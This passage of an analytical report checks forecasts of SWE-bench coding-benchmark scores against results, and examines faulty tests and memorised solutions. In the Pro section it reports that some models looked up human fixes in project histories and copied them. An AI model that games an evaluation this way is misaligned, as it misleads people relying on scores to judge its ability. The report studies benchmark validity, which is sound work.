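
E = a + bt

where b is the number of rating points the best model gains per year. The second step is an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀)))

Here p is the solve rate, E₀ is the rating at which a model solves half the tasks, and k determines how steeply scores rise with the rating. Substituting the first equation into the second and taking log-odds gives

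ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(a − E₀) + kbt

Only t varies on the right-hand side, so the log-odds of solving a task rise linearly over time. Fitting a straight line to the log-odds of past SWE-bench scores, without using Elo ratings, involves the same assumption.

Elo ratings allow b to be estimated from a longer record, because SWE-bench Verified was only six months old and far more models had Elo ratings than had scores on it. But the forecast then assumes that people's votes on chat answers track models' ability to repair software, which may not be true.

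Pimpale and colleagues backtested the six methods by hiding later results and checking how well each method predicted them from earlier ones. On 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the method that uses release date and Elo was competitive with the others. But that leaderboard consists of tests like maths problems and multiple-choice science questions, which need no scaffold. The backtest couldn't show whether the method would handle different scaffolds well, which was later the forecast's biggest problem.

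### The forecast for the best systems

The 87% forecast was for state-of-the-art agents with carefully optimized scaffolds, tools and prompts. At the start of January 2026, the best single-attempt score was Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, so the forecast was 6.1 points too high, or 0.46 in log-odds. Using Anthropic's parallel-attempt score of 82.0% would reduce the error to 5 points. The same paper's list of contributions gives the forecast as 85%, perhaps left over from an earlier draft. That figure would have been about 4 points above the single-attempt score.

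This is within a point of the AI Digest survey's median of 88%, so the two were about equally accurate. The formula did not account for reasoning models, faulty tasks or Anthropic's priorities, all of which the survey's several hundred respondents had written about. Its forecast was much better than the 94.2% that the Harvard group gave on Metaculus in the same month, though worse than the other Metaculus group's 79.8%.

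The formula did better at predicting when a model would reach 90%. In February 2025, the median forecast from 13 people on Metaculus was September 2025, six and a half months too early. Pimpale and colleagues' central forecast, around March 2026, was only about a month too early. If only generally available models count, a model reached 90% in June 2026, and their forecast was about three months too early.

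Their interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. It contained the result, but it spanned nearly two years, so this is only weak evidence of accuracy. It did at least exclude the Metaculus median, and it sensibly left much more room for a late date than an early one.

The forecast also looked accurate partly because of lucky timing. In early April, the forecast curve stood at roughly 91%. On 6 April, the best reported score was still 80.9%, about 10 points below the curve. The next day, Mythos Preview's reported score of 93.9% was about 3 points above it. The curve was roughly right about how far scores would rise by the spring, but it could not have predicted a winter with no progress followed by a 13-point jump.

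### The forecast for simple scaffolds

The 54% forecast was for general-purpose agents with little elicitation, so checking it requires scores from around January 2026 for the best models in a simple scaffold. Several groups have published such scores.

| Scaffold | Tester | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | SWE-bench team | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| | | Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% |
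| | | GPT-5.2 | 72.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| | | GPT-5.2 | 75.8% |
| SWE-agent, 50 tasks | Princeton | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% |
| Generalist agent, 50 tasks | Princeton | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% |

The SWE-bench team's "bash only" results are the fairest comparison. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) gives the percentages. They come from a February run, but all three models in the table were available by the end of December. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 22.8 percentage points above the forecast.

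Pimpale and colleagues expected simply equipped agents to go from 54% in January 2026 to 90% in January 2028, a rise of about 1.02 in log-odds per year. The 54% forecast was too low by 1.04 in log-odds, more than twice the error for the best systems. At the forecast rate, simple agents would have reached their actual score of 76.8% in about January 2027, so they were a year ahead of the forecast.

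The 54% forecast looked low even when it came out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 49% with Anthropic's deliberately simple scaffold in October 2024, so the forecast implied a gain of only 5 points in 14 months. In July 2025, according to SWE-bench's news page, mini-SWE-agent scored 65% with 100 lines of Python. Simple agents had therefore passed the forecast for January 2026 at least about six months early.

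One possible defence of the forecast is that mini-SWE-agent itself improved. Version 1 extracts a model's commands from its written answer, while version 2 lets the model issue them through the tool-calling interface that laboratories now train models to use. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions aren't necessarily comparable. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of how evaluation errors change between versions of an agent, reports mixed results for two models, apparently on a subset of the tasks. With version 2, GPT-5.2's score rose from 71.6% to 76.0%, while GPT-5 mini's fell from 62.4% to 56.4%.

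This could account for a few of the 23 points but not most of them. With version 1, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.0% on the same tasks, still 18 points above the forecast.

A better defence is that "simple" can mean much less specialized than mini-SWE-agent, which is small but only repairs software. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard tests models on a random 50 of the 500 tasks, and one of its scaffolds is a generalist agent, which produced the 44% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the same reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% with SWE-agent and 40% with what is presumably the generalist agent. Judged against the generalist agent's scores, a forecast of 54% was too high. The comparison is rough because a score in the forties on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, but sampling error can't explain Sonnet's 32-point gap.

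Careless use can push scores lower still. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how academic studies test AI models, starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% and applies nine downgrades of the kind it found to be common, which reduce the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct measurements on SWE-bench Verified, and the others come from the closest tests available, so the final figure is an illustration. Even so, it shows that a forecast for "low elicitation" can be almost any number unless the forecaster names the scaffold.

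### The gap that closed

Pimpale and colleagues' larger mistake was in forecasting the gap between the best agents and simply equipped ones. They predicted 33 points, but for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's own score and the bash-only score differed by 4 points.

Simple agents were forecast to reach 90% in January 2028, which now looks about a year and a half too late. By the summer of 2026, ten models had scored at least 92% in Vals AI's tests with a command line as their only tool. They included Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.0%, slightly above Anthropic's own figure, and GLM 5.3 Flash, a small Chinese model that cost about 2 cents per task.

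Models probably learned to do what a good scaffold used to do for them. In 2024 a scaffold could help a lot by searching for the right file, telling the model to reproduce the bug first, or catching badly formed edits. A model that has practised thousands of such tasks in training does most of this unprompted. Tests on SWE-bench Pro fit this explanation. CAIS found that OpenAI's own coding tool added 25 points to GPT-5's score compared with a plain command line, but only 4 points to GPT-5.4's.

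The gap hasn't closed for every model. GPT-5.4 nano, a much smaller model, scored 37.4% on the same benchmark with the plain command line and 52.1% with OpenAI's tool. Good scaffolds still seem to help weaker models a lot, which is a reason to expect a similar gap whenever a benchmark is new and hard.

### Were the forecasts too cautious about reasoning models?

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method did not account for recent progress in inference compute, the computing power a model uses to produce an answer. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 had just shown how much inference compute could help, so some of the team thought the forecasts were too conservative.

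The paper's warning that its forecast might be too low was correct for simple agents, where the forecast was far too low. For the best systems, the forecast was too high in January 2026, so any upward adjustment for reasoning would have increased the error. In April, it was about 3 points too low.

The reason they gave seems only partly correct. If longer reasoning during the test had produced the extra 23 points, turning reasoning up or down should change scores a lot. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, setting GPT-5.2 to high reasoning raised its score only from 70.8% to 71.6%. On Princeton's 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% with a high reasoning budget and 68% without one, a difference of two tasks, and Claude Opus 4.1 did worse with the high budget than without it.

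The gains more likely came from training. Laboratories trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This method is very well suited to software tasks with tests. If so, the rise of reasoning models and the rise of SWE-bench scores both resulted from the same change in training, and a curve fitted to models from before the change would not predict either.

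### A forecast from two scores

Two scores are enough to make a forecast of this type. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on 22 October 2024, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 74.5% on 5 August 2025. Their log-odds are −0.04 and 1.07, a rise of 1.11 in 287 days, or 0.00388 per day.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November, 111 days after Opus 4.1. By then the line had reached 1.07 + 111 × 0.00388 = 1.50, which converts to 1/(1 + e^(−1.50)), or 82%. The actual score was 80.9%. The line reaches 2.20, the log-odds of 90%, 290 days after Opus 4.1, in late May 2026. Mythos Preview reached 90% about six weeks earlier.

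The choice of points for this forecast relies heavily on hindsight, although the result looks better for November than almost any forecast people made. It leaves out o3's 71.7%, the most famous score of the previous winter, and nobody could have known in advance that this would help. The table shows the forecasts that other reasonable choices produce. The two leaderboard scores from 2025 are the best that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) found by 17 July and that Martinez and Franch found by 18 September.

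| Scores that define the line | Forecast for 24 November 2025 | Forecast date of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 49.0% (October 2024) and o3's 71.7% (December 2024) | over 99% | March 2025 |
| 49.0% (October 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% (February 2025) | 84% | March 2026 |
| GPT-4o's 33.2% (August 2024) and 74.5% (August 2025) | 84% | March 2026 |
| 49.0% (October 2024) and 74.5% (August 2025) | 82% | May 2026 |
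| 49.0% (October 2024) and the leaderboard's 76.8% (September 2025) | 81% | June 2026 |
| The leaderboard's 75.2% (July 2025) and 76.8% (September 2025) | 78% | September 2027 |
| o3's 71.7% (December 2024) and 74.5% (August 2025) | 76% | July 2030 |
| **Result** | **80.9%** | **April 2026** |

The forecast dates for reaching 90% span more than five years. The worst rows either include o3 or use two scores only a couple of months apart. When the scores are at least four months apart and neither is o3's, the forecasts for November are all between 81% and 84%, and the forecast dates for 90% are between March and June 2026. So the method works tolerably well if the forecaster excludes unusual results and uses a long enough period. But an unusual result may also be the first sign of faster progress, and in December 2024 many people reasonably interpreted o3's score that way.

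Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month that Pimpale and colleagues published their forecast. The line through that model, extended to 1 January 2026, gives 86%, and it reaches 90% in late March. Their more elaborate method, which used Elo ratings, gave 87% for the same date and 90% around March. The Elo ratings therefore changed the forecast very little, at least for the best systems on this benchmark.

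Small differences in the scores also change the forecast date. If Claude Opus 4.1 had solved ten more of the 500 tasks, the line in the worked example would reach 90% at the beginning of April 2026. Ten fewer would move the date to late July. Chance alone could easily change a score by ten tasks, so a date forecast this way should come with a range of at least several months.

Extrapolating from only a few scores can give absurd results. By February 2026, the two latest Claude Opus models had scored 80.9% and 80.8%, and extending a straight line through those two scores would forecast a lower score for every later model.

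The assumed ceiling also affects the date. The calculation above lets scores approach 100%. With a ceiling of 95%, to allow for faulty tasks, the same two scores give a forecast of 81.1% for 24 November, which is almost exactly right. But the forecast then reaches 90% in mid-August 2026, four months late, and the ceiling rules out the 96.0% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July. The choice of ceiling has a large effect only near the top of the range, which is where most people wanted forecasts.

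### Epoch AI's curve to 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, used much the same method in September 2025. Its researchers collected scores from leaderboards and company announcements, kept only those that could have been the best when they came out, and fitted an S-shaped curve to them over time. They used no other information about the models, such as training compute. They concluded that SWE-bench was "on track to be solved in 2026".

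Epoch AI's forecast that the benchmark would be "solved" was correct. The best single-attempt score was 74.9% when the report appeared and 96.0% by July 2026. Epoch AI didn't define "solved", but scores passed 90% in April and 95% in June, so the forecast holds under any reasonable threshold, given that some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty.

A forecast that names only a year is easier to get right than one that names a score. Still, many people doubted that progress would continue after the slow summer of 2025, and the curve predicted later progress better than that summer's pace did. The report also handled uncertainty well. It included 90% prediction bands around its curves and stated that the true uncertainty was larger, because the bands assume the past trend continues.

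The paper argued that faulty tasks would make little difference to the fit, since most scores were still well below any ceiling. The worked example supports this for forecasts of scores in the low eighties, but not for forecasts of when models will gain the last few points.

### Can a general capability score predict SWE-bench?

Epoch AI has also tried to put all models on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their method also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score is

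score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the second step of Pimpale and colleagues' method with a different measure of capability. Ho and colleagues fit C, D and α to all the scores at once, so they can compare models that were never scored on the same test through other models and tests. The fit uses neither time nor compute. When they plotted capability against release date, the best models gained roughly 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

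The paper extends this trend to October 2028 but gives no SWE-bench forecast. A rough one can be calculated from its estimates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.97 and scored 49.0%, while GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and scored 74.9%. Those two points give an α of 1.67 and a D of 1.99. If capability grows by 0.55 units per year from GPT-5's level, it reaches 2.87 by January 2026, which converts to a score of 81%, compared with an actual score of 80.9%.

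The same calculation predicts a score of 90% in October 2026, six months too late. Even at 0.67 units per year, the fast end of the interval, the predicted date is August.

The match for January is partly a coincidence, because the same calculation with another pair of models produces a very different result. Claude Opus 4 has a capability of only 2.26 but scored 72.5%. Using that score instead of GPT-5's makes the curve twice as steep, and it then predicts 91% for GPT-5, 16 points above its real score. GPT-5 was more than eight months of progress ahead of Claude Opus 4 on the general scale, but only 2.4 points ahead on SWE-bench Verified.

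Ho and colleagues singled out SWE-bench Verified as a benchmark their model fits badly. It predicted scores that were too low for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They saw this as weak evidence that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for coding. If so, a forecast of general capability will underestimate SWE-bench scores whenever Anthropic leads, as it did for nearly all of the period from late 2025.

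The S-curve seems sound. Stanford's AIMS lab fitted an even simpler version to 134 systems on the 500 Verified tasks, with one number for each system's ability and one for each task's difficulty. The lab estimated these numbers from 80% of the 67,000 results and used them to predict the rest. The model gave a success a higher probability than a failure in 94% of such pairs drawn from the results it hadn't seen. A single number can therefore describe a system's ability on SWE-bench very well, but that number has to come from SWE-bench results. An Elo rating or an average over other benchmarks is a weaker substitute.

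METR calculates time horizons with a similar curve, using task length in place of difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that the time horizon on SWE-bench Verified tasks doubled about every 70 days through 2024.

*PACE* (2026) avoids some of this weakness by selecting a few hundred questions from cheaper tests that together predict a model's score on an agent benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. This saves money, since running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks costs about $600. But it needs a finished model to test, so it can't predict the scores of future models.

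### Forecasts from training compute

Other researchers forecast benchmark scores from training compute instead of dates. In their 2024 work on observational scaling laws, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto estimated how efficiently each family of models turns compute into general capability, then used an S-curve to predict scores from capability. Pimpale and colleagues decided against this approach for the best models. They argued that it can work well within one family but would underestimate future scores because it misses the improvements in algorithms that come with each new family.

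*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) examined how stable such curves are by estimating the best score that models with a given amount of pretraining compute can be expected to reach after further training. An S-curve described this limit well, and for most tasks the curve remained stable as newer models came out. In mathematical reasoning, however, newer models scored higher with the same compute. The study gives no SWE-bench forecast, but coding resembles mathematics in that a computer can often check an answer automatically and a model can learn from the result. A compute curve for SWE-bench from 2024 would therefore probably have gone out of date in the same way.

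It is also hard to find out how much compute the leading models used. Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but instead wrote *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, which explains why the data were inadequate for a forecast. Costa examined the public record for 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system in the sample from 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had an estimate, but these models rarely set records.

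A compute-based forecast of SWE-bench Verified scores is almost impossible to check against the most important results, the recent records. Anthropic's closed models set every record after November 2025, and an outsider would have to guess how much compute went into each one.

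## Did faulty tasks and memorised solutions distort the scores?

Faulty tasks and memorised solutions both distorted scores, though by less than many people thought in early 2026. Some SWE-bench Verified tasks have tests that reject correct fixes, which lowers scores, and models have seen some of the fixes in training, which raises them. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit that seemed to show that models could score no more than about 84% without memorised solutions. Within five months the best score was 96%, so models must have solved most of the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible.

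### How a correct fix can fail

OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on Verified and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 138 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow because they required details that the task never mentioned. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide because they checked for features that the task didn't specify. Another seven (5.1%) had other faults.

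Task pylint-4551 has a narrow test. A user reported that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the project's tests import by name, but the user's report doesn't mention that name. A model could fix the diagrams correctly, call its function something else and still fail, because Python stops with an import error before it runs the tests in that file.

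The tests for task sympy-18199 cover three bugs in one function that the original programmer fixed at once, but the task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI had checked all of these tasks for this kind of fault in its 2024 review and passed them. Such faults are much easier to notice after a good solution has failed than when reading the task.

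### A ceiling of 84%

The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500 in Verified. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tasks looked like a good explanation for why progress had nearly stopped.

Brand and Denain had estimated a much higher ceiling eight months earlier. They took the five best entries on the official leaderboard and found 85 tasks that none of them had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks would make up about 6% of the benchmark, or 10% if the rate also held for tasks that only one or two of the entries had solved. They had deliberately judged strictly, so they thought the true figure could be as low as 5%.

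| Basis of the estimate | Tasks ruled out | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, low estimate | 5% | 95% |
| Brand and Denain, high estimate | 10% | 90% |
| Tasks no model had solved in Epoch AI's runs by January 2026 | 13% | 87% |
| OpenAI's audit, February 2026 | 16.4% | 83.6% |

The 87% in the third row already slightly exceeded OpenAI's implied ceiling. The 87% can't be a true ceiling either, because it is calculated as if every task that models hadn't yet solved were unsolvable.

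A bigger problem for the 84% figure is that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible, according to its post. If those 31 are among the 82 faulty ones, only 51 of these remained unsolved, and the ceiling was already at least 90% on the day of the announcement. OpenAI cited the 31 solutions as a sign that the model had seen the answers, but a forecaster estimating the ceiling on published scores still has to count them.

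Scores in 2026 ruled out the low ceilings. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, so it must have solved at least 51 of the 82 faulty tasks in an average run, even if it solved all the other 418. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% in July, which required solving at least 62. Even Brand and Denain's highest ceiling, 95%, was slightly too low. Epoch AI still repeats their estimate of the share of faulty tasks, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". That estimate can still be right, because some faulty tasks can be solved.

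A model at 80.9% can gain only about 3 more points if the ceiling is 84%, but about 16 if it is 97%. The commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* who hadn't been sure that 93.9% was possible had been converting Verified scores into time horizons, but never published the results. The commenter thought the converted figures "could really be anything" because it wasn't clear where scores would level off.

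### How did models pass the ceiling?

One explanation is that many of the tasks were hard but not impossible. OpenAI described the faulty tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", and the difference between the two matters for a forecast. Its selection also included tasks that o3 solved in some runs but not others, so those tasks were not impossible.

The scores by difficulty support this explanation. Vals AI gives the share that each model solved, grouped by the original reviewers' estimates of how long a fix would take:

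| Expected time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 88% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 75% | 97% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 40% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of late 2025, failed 12% of the shortest tasks and 60% of those expected to take one to four hours. If faulty tests had caused nearly all its failures, task length should have mattered much less, although tasks that need bigger changes probably leave more details unstated. So some of its failures were due to the difficulty of the problems. By the summer of 2026, length hardly mattered. The version of DeepSeek V4 Pro that Vals AI tested solved all 45 of the longest tasks and failed only shorter ones.

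Those last failures seem much more likely to come from faulty tests. Seven models from five companies scored between 95% and 97% when Vals AI tested them, which suggests a real limit on scores. The limit is probably about 97% or a little higher, since Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0%.

Newer models may also be better at guessing what the tests require. OpenAI acknowledges that some models might create a function called `get_annotation` without being told to. Exposure to a lot of a project's code helps a model predict how its programmers name things, just as it helps a human contributor.

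Doing more than the task asks can also raise a SWE-bench score, because tests that are too wide check for work that nobody requested. On a task like sympy-18199, a model would pass only if it also repaired the neighbouring bugs. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5, at its highest effort settings, made extra improvements to the code on another coding benchmark, FrontierCode. Its score fell because FrontierCode penalises unrequested changes. Anthropic didn't test whether this habit raised the model's SWE-bench scores, but it probably did on some tasks.

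The last explanation, and the most troubling for anyone using the scores to measure ability, is that models remembered the fixes.

### What did the models remember?

GPT-5.2's work on task django-14725 shows how memory can help. The tests require a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a setting with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and concluded that the hidden tests would check for it. An experienced Django developer might know this too. But the task uses the version of Django from before the change, so the model was in effect drawing on knowledge of the later solution.

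OpenAI then looked for memorised solutions in its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each Verified task, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests, then allowed it 15 turns to draw task-specific information out of the model being tested. Another AI model rated how much came out. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away.

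All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the task description and the correct change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It produced the exact condition in the human fix, which also covers a missing password, even though the hint didn't mention passwords.

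The Claude Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence than OpenAI suggests. It shows that the model had memorised code from Astropy, an astronomy library, but doesn't really show that it had memorised the solution. The model quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but the human fix deleted those lines, so they were part of the old code that every model receives with the task. GPT-5's question had also already revealed that the fix stopped an automatic conversion.

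OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly depended on how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not estimate the effect in points. As a rough guide, if GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks from memory, that added 6.2 points to its score. Memory probably added less than that on those tasks, because some of them were presumably just hard, but it could also have helped with tasks that have no faults.

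Press (2026), who co-created SWE-bench, rejects the idea that public data makes such benchmarks invalid. Scores on them start near 0%, and Press argues that they would start much higher if models memorised the answers. This is a good argument for 2023, when Claude 2 solved only 1.96% of tasks although their fixes had been public for months or years. It is weaker for 2026, because larger models can memorise more and the tasks and their solutions have spread much further online since the benchmark became famous.

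Agents can also look up the human fix during a test if it is still in the project's saved history or available online. Epoch AI prevents this by removing all history after the original issue and blocking network access.

### Anthropic's memorisation checks

After scores jumped in April 2026, Anthropic addressed memorisation in the system card for Mythos Preview. It used a Claude model to compare every patch with the human fix and estimate the probability that the patch came from memory. Signs of memory included identical code where other approaches would have worked, and comments with the same distinctive wording. The Claude model was supposed to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program separately looked for long matches between comments.

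If either check flagged any model's attempt at a task, Anthropic removed that task for all the models and recalculated their scores. At its reference threshold of 0.7, this removed between 8% and 15% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On Verified, its lead was therefore still at least 9.6 points, compared with 13.1 before the removal. Anthropic repeated the calculation across the full range of thresholds, and Mythos Preview stayed well ahead.

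Anthropic concluded that memorisation doesn't explain the improvement. The evidence is fairly strong, but the check has limits. As Anthropic put flagged tasks back in, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that this is what one would expect if Mythos Preview had memorised some of the harder tasks. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then produced a patch with exactly the same helper functions as the human fix, which suggests that skill and memory can both play a part in a single run.

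The check is also better at comparing models than at finding any one model's true level. If all the models remember the same fix, their scores all rise and the gap between them doesn't change. A check that looks for copied code may miss a single remembered name, such as `edit_only`, which can be enough to pass a narrow test.

Anthropic said less about memorisation as scores rose further. The June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 refers readers back to the April check. The SWE-bench section of the July card, which reports Claude Opus 5's 96.0%, doesn't mention memorisation. The published check therefore covers the rise to 93.9% but not the later rise to 96.0%.

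Tests that the models can't have seen are better evidence that the jump was real. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Anthropic had finished collecting Mythos Preview's training data. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on it, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the Olympiad tests mathematics rather than software skills.

DeepSWE's creators wrote its 113 long software tasks from scratch so that models would not have memorised the solutions. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 scored 68.8% on DeepSWE, 9.8 points more than Claude Opus 4.8. The gain between the same two models was 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, where there was less room to improve. If memorisation had caused most of the gains on SWE-bench, the gain on DeepSWE should have been much smaller.

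However, the leading company on DeepSWE is not the same as on Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% on DeepSWE, about 4 points more than Claude Opus 5, but scored 14.6 points less than Opus 5 on Pro. Anthropic's models may have memorised more of Pro or be better at guessing what its faulty tests require. The companies also report their own Pro scores, so differences in scaffolds could explain some of the gap.

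### SWE-bench Pro had the same problems

When OpenAI abandoned Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, where its contamination tests had found fewer and milder cases and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The next day, a LessWrong post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* argued against switching. It reports an audit of 100 random Pro tasks, done with Claude's help, in which many of the tests were too lenient.

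One of these tasks is to let users of a web forum register with an invitation and no email address. The tests always supply an email address, so they don't check whether the new feature works. In another task, a project's "is not one of" operator behaved exactly like "is one of", and the tests require that wrong behaviour, so a correct solution fails.

OpenAI came to a similar conclusion in July 2026, after auditing all 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

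Lenient tests raise scores, so the ceiling can be above 70% even if 30% of tasks are broken. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents and researcher did so in 4.1%. Without those tasks, about 23% to 25% had faults that could make a correct fix fail, which implies a ceiling of 75% to 77%. But Claude Mythos 5 had already scored 80.3%, so the ceiling argument failed on Pro as well. This time, the higher score came before the audit.

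OpenAI may also have missed many lenient tests. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but when a test accepts a bad fix, the attempt is recorded as a success. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they couldn't find lenient tests in the others.

Anthropic's April check found signs of memorisation on Pro too, although the same system card says Pro has no public leakage of solutions. By June, Anthropic had changed this to "reduced" leakage. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI put a warning about memorisation next to the Pro score in its GPT-5.5 announcement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models also looked up solutions in projects' histories and copied them.

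### Ability or a published number?

A forecast of a SWE-bench score can be a prediction about the published score or about how well AI can repair software. Faulty tasks and memorised fixes make the score a less accurate measure of that ability, so the same forecast can be right about the score and wrong about the ability.

The AI Digest survey's median forecast of 88% was too high compared with Claude Opus 4.5's published score of 80.9%. But the published score includes tasks that OpenAI reported as faulty. If Opus 4.5 solved 31 of those, as GPT-5.2 apparently did, it solved about 89% of the 418 tasks with no reported fault, and the forecast was almost exactly right for those tasks. If it solved none of the faulty tasks, it solved 97% of the sound ones, and the forecast was 9 points too low. Excluding solutions that the model had memorised would lower these percentages.

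So a grader who can choose the definition afterwards can turn an overestimate into a success or even an underestimate. It is fairest to grade each forecast against the measure specified in its question. Nearly all Metaculus and Manifold questions were about a published score, so forecasters had to account for faulty tests and memorised fixes. They could have known about both problems, at least in outline.

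*AI 2027* differs in using its 85% forecast to describe how capable coding agents would be. For that purpose, an error of a few points in either direction is within the benchmark's uncertainty, and the 10-point miss is only modest evidence that the forecast was wrong about ability.

Nobody outside OpenAI can do this calculation properly, because OpenAI hasn't published its verdicts on individual tasks. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should include its audit results and a second score for any subset of cleaner tasks. Forecasting questions could then use the second score, which would reflect ability much more closely.

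## Were most forecasts too low, and why did they miss?

Only three of the 20 SWE-bench forecasts in the table were too low; ten were too high and seven were close. "Close" means within 2 points for a score and within two months for a date. A date that was too early counts as too high, because the forecaster expected faster progress than occurred. Scores are for SWE-bench Verified unless the table names another benchmark.

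| Made | Forecaster | Target | Predicted | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | LessWrong user's bet | Best score within six months | 80% | Under 50% | Too high |
| About August 2024 | LessWrong user's curve | First score of 80% | November 2025 | November 2025 | Close |
| 2024, at closing | Metaculus | Best score of 2024, original SWE-bench | 30.9% | 29.4% | Close |
| November 2024 | Dario Amodei | Best score a year later | 90% | 80.9% | Too high |
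| December 2024 | Metaculus, five people | Best score of 2025 | 79.8% | 80.9% | Close |
| January 2025 | AI Digest survey | Best score of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, Harvard group | Best score of 2025 | 94.2% | 80.9% | Too high |
| February 2025 | Manifold, real prizes | Best score of 2025 | 86% | 80.9% | Too high |
| February 2025 | Metaculus | First score of 75% | 29 July 2025 | 12 June 2025 | Close |
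| February 2025 | Metaculus | First score of 90% | 21 September 2025 | 7 April 2026 | Too high |
| February 2025 | Statistical model | Best systems, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | Too high |
| February 2025 | Statistical model | Best systems, first 90% | March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Close |
| February 2025 | Statistical model | Simple agents, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% | Too low |
| February 2025 | Statistical model | Simple agents, first 90% | January 2028 | Summer 2026 | Too low |
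| April 2025 | AI 2027 | Best score by end of August 2025 | 85% | 74.9% | Too high |
| September 2025 | Metaculus | First score of 90% | 7 January 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Too high |
| September 2025 | Epoch AI's curve | Benchmark "solved" | 2026 | 2026 | Close |
| October 2025 | Manifold, play money | Best score of 2025 | 82.6% | 80.9% | Close |
| October 2025 | Manifold, second market | Best score of 2025 | 85.4% | 80.9% | Too high |
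| December 2025 | Manifold | First score of 95% | March 2027 | June 2026 | Too low |

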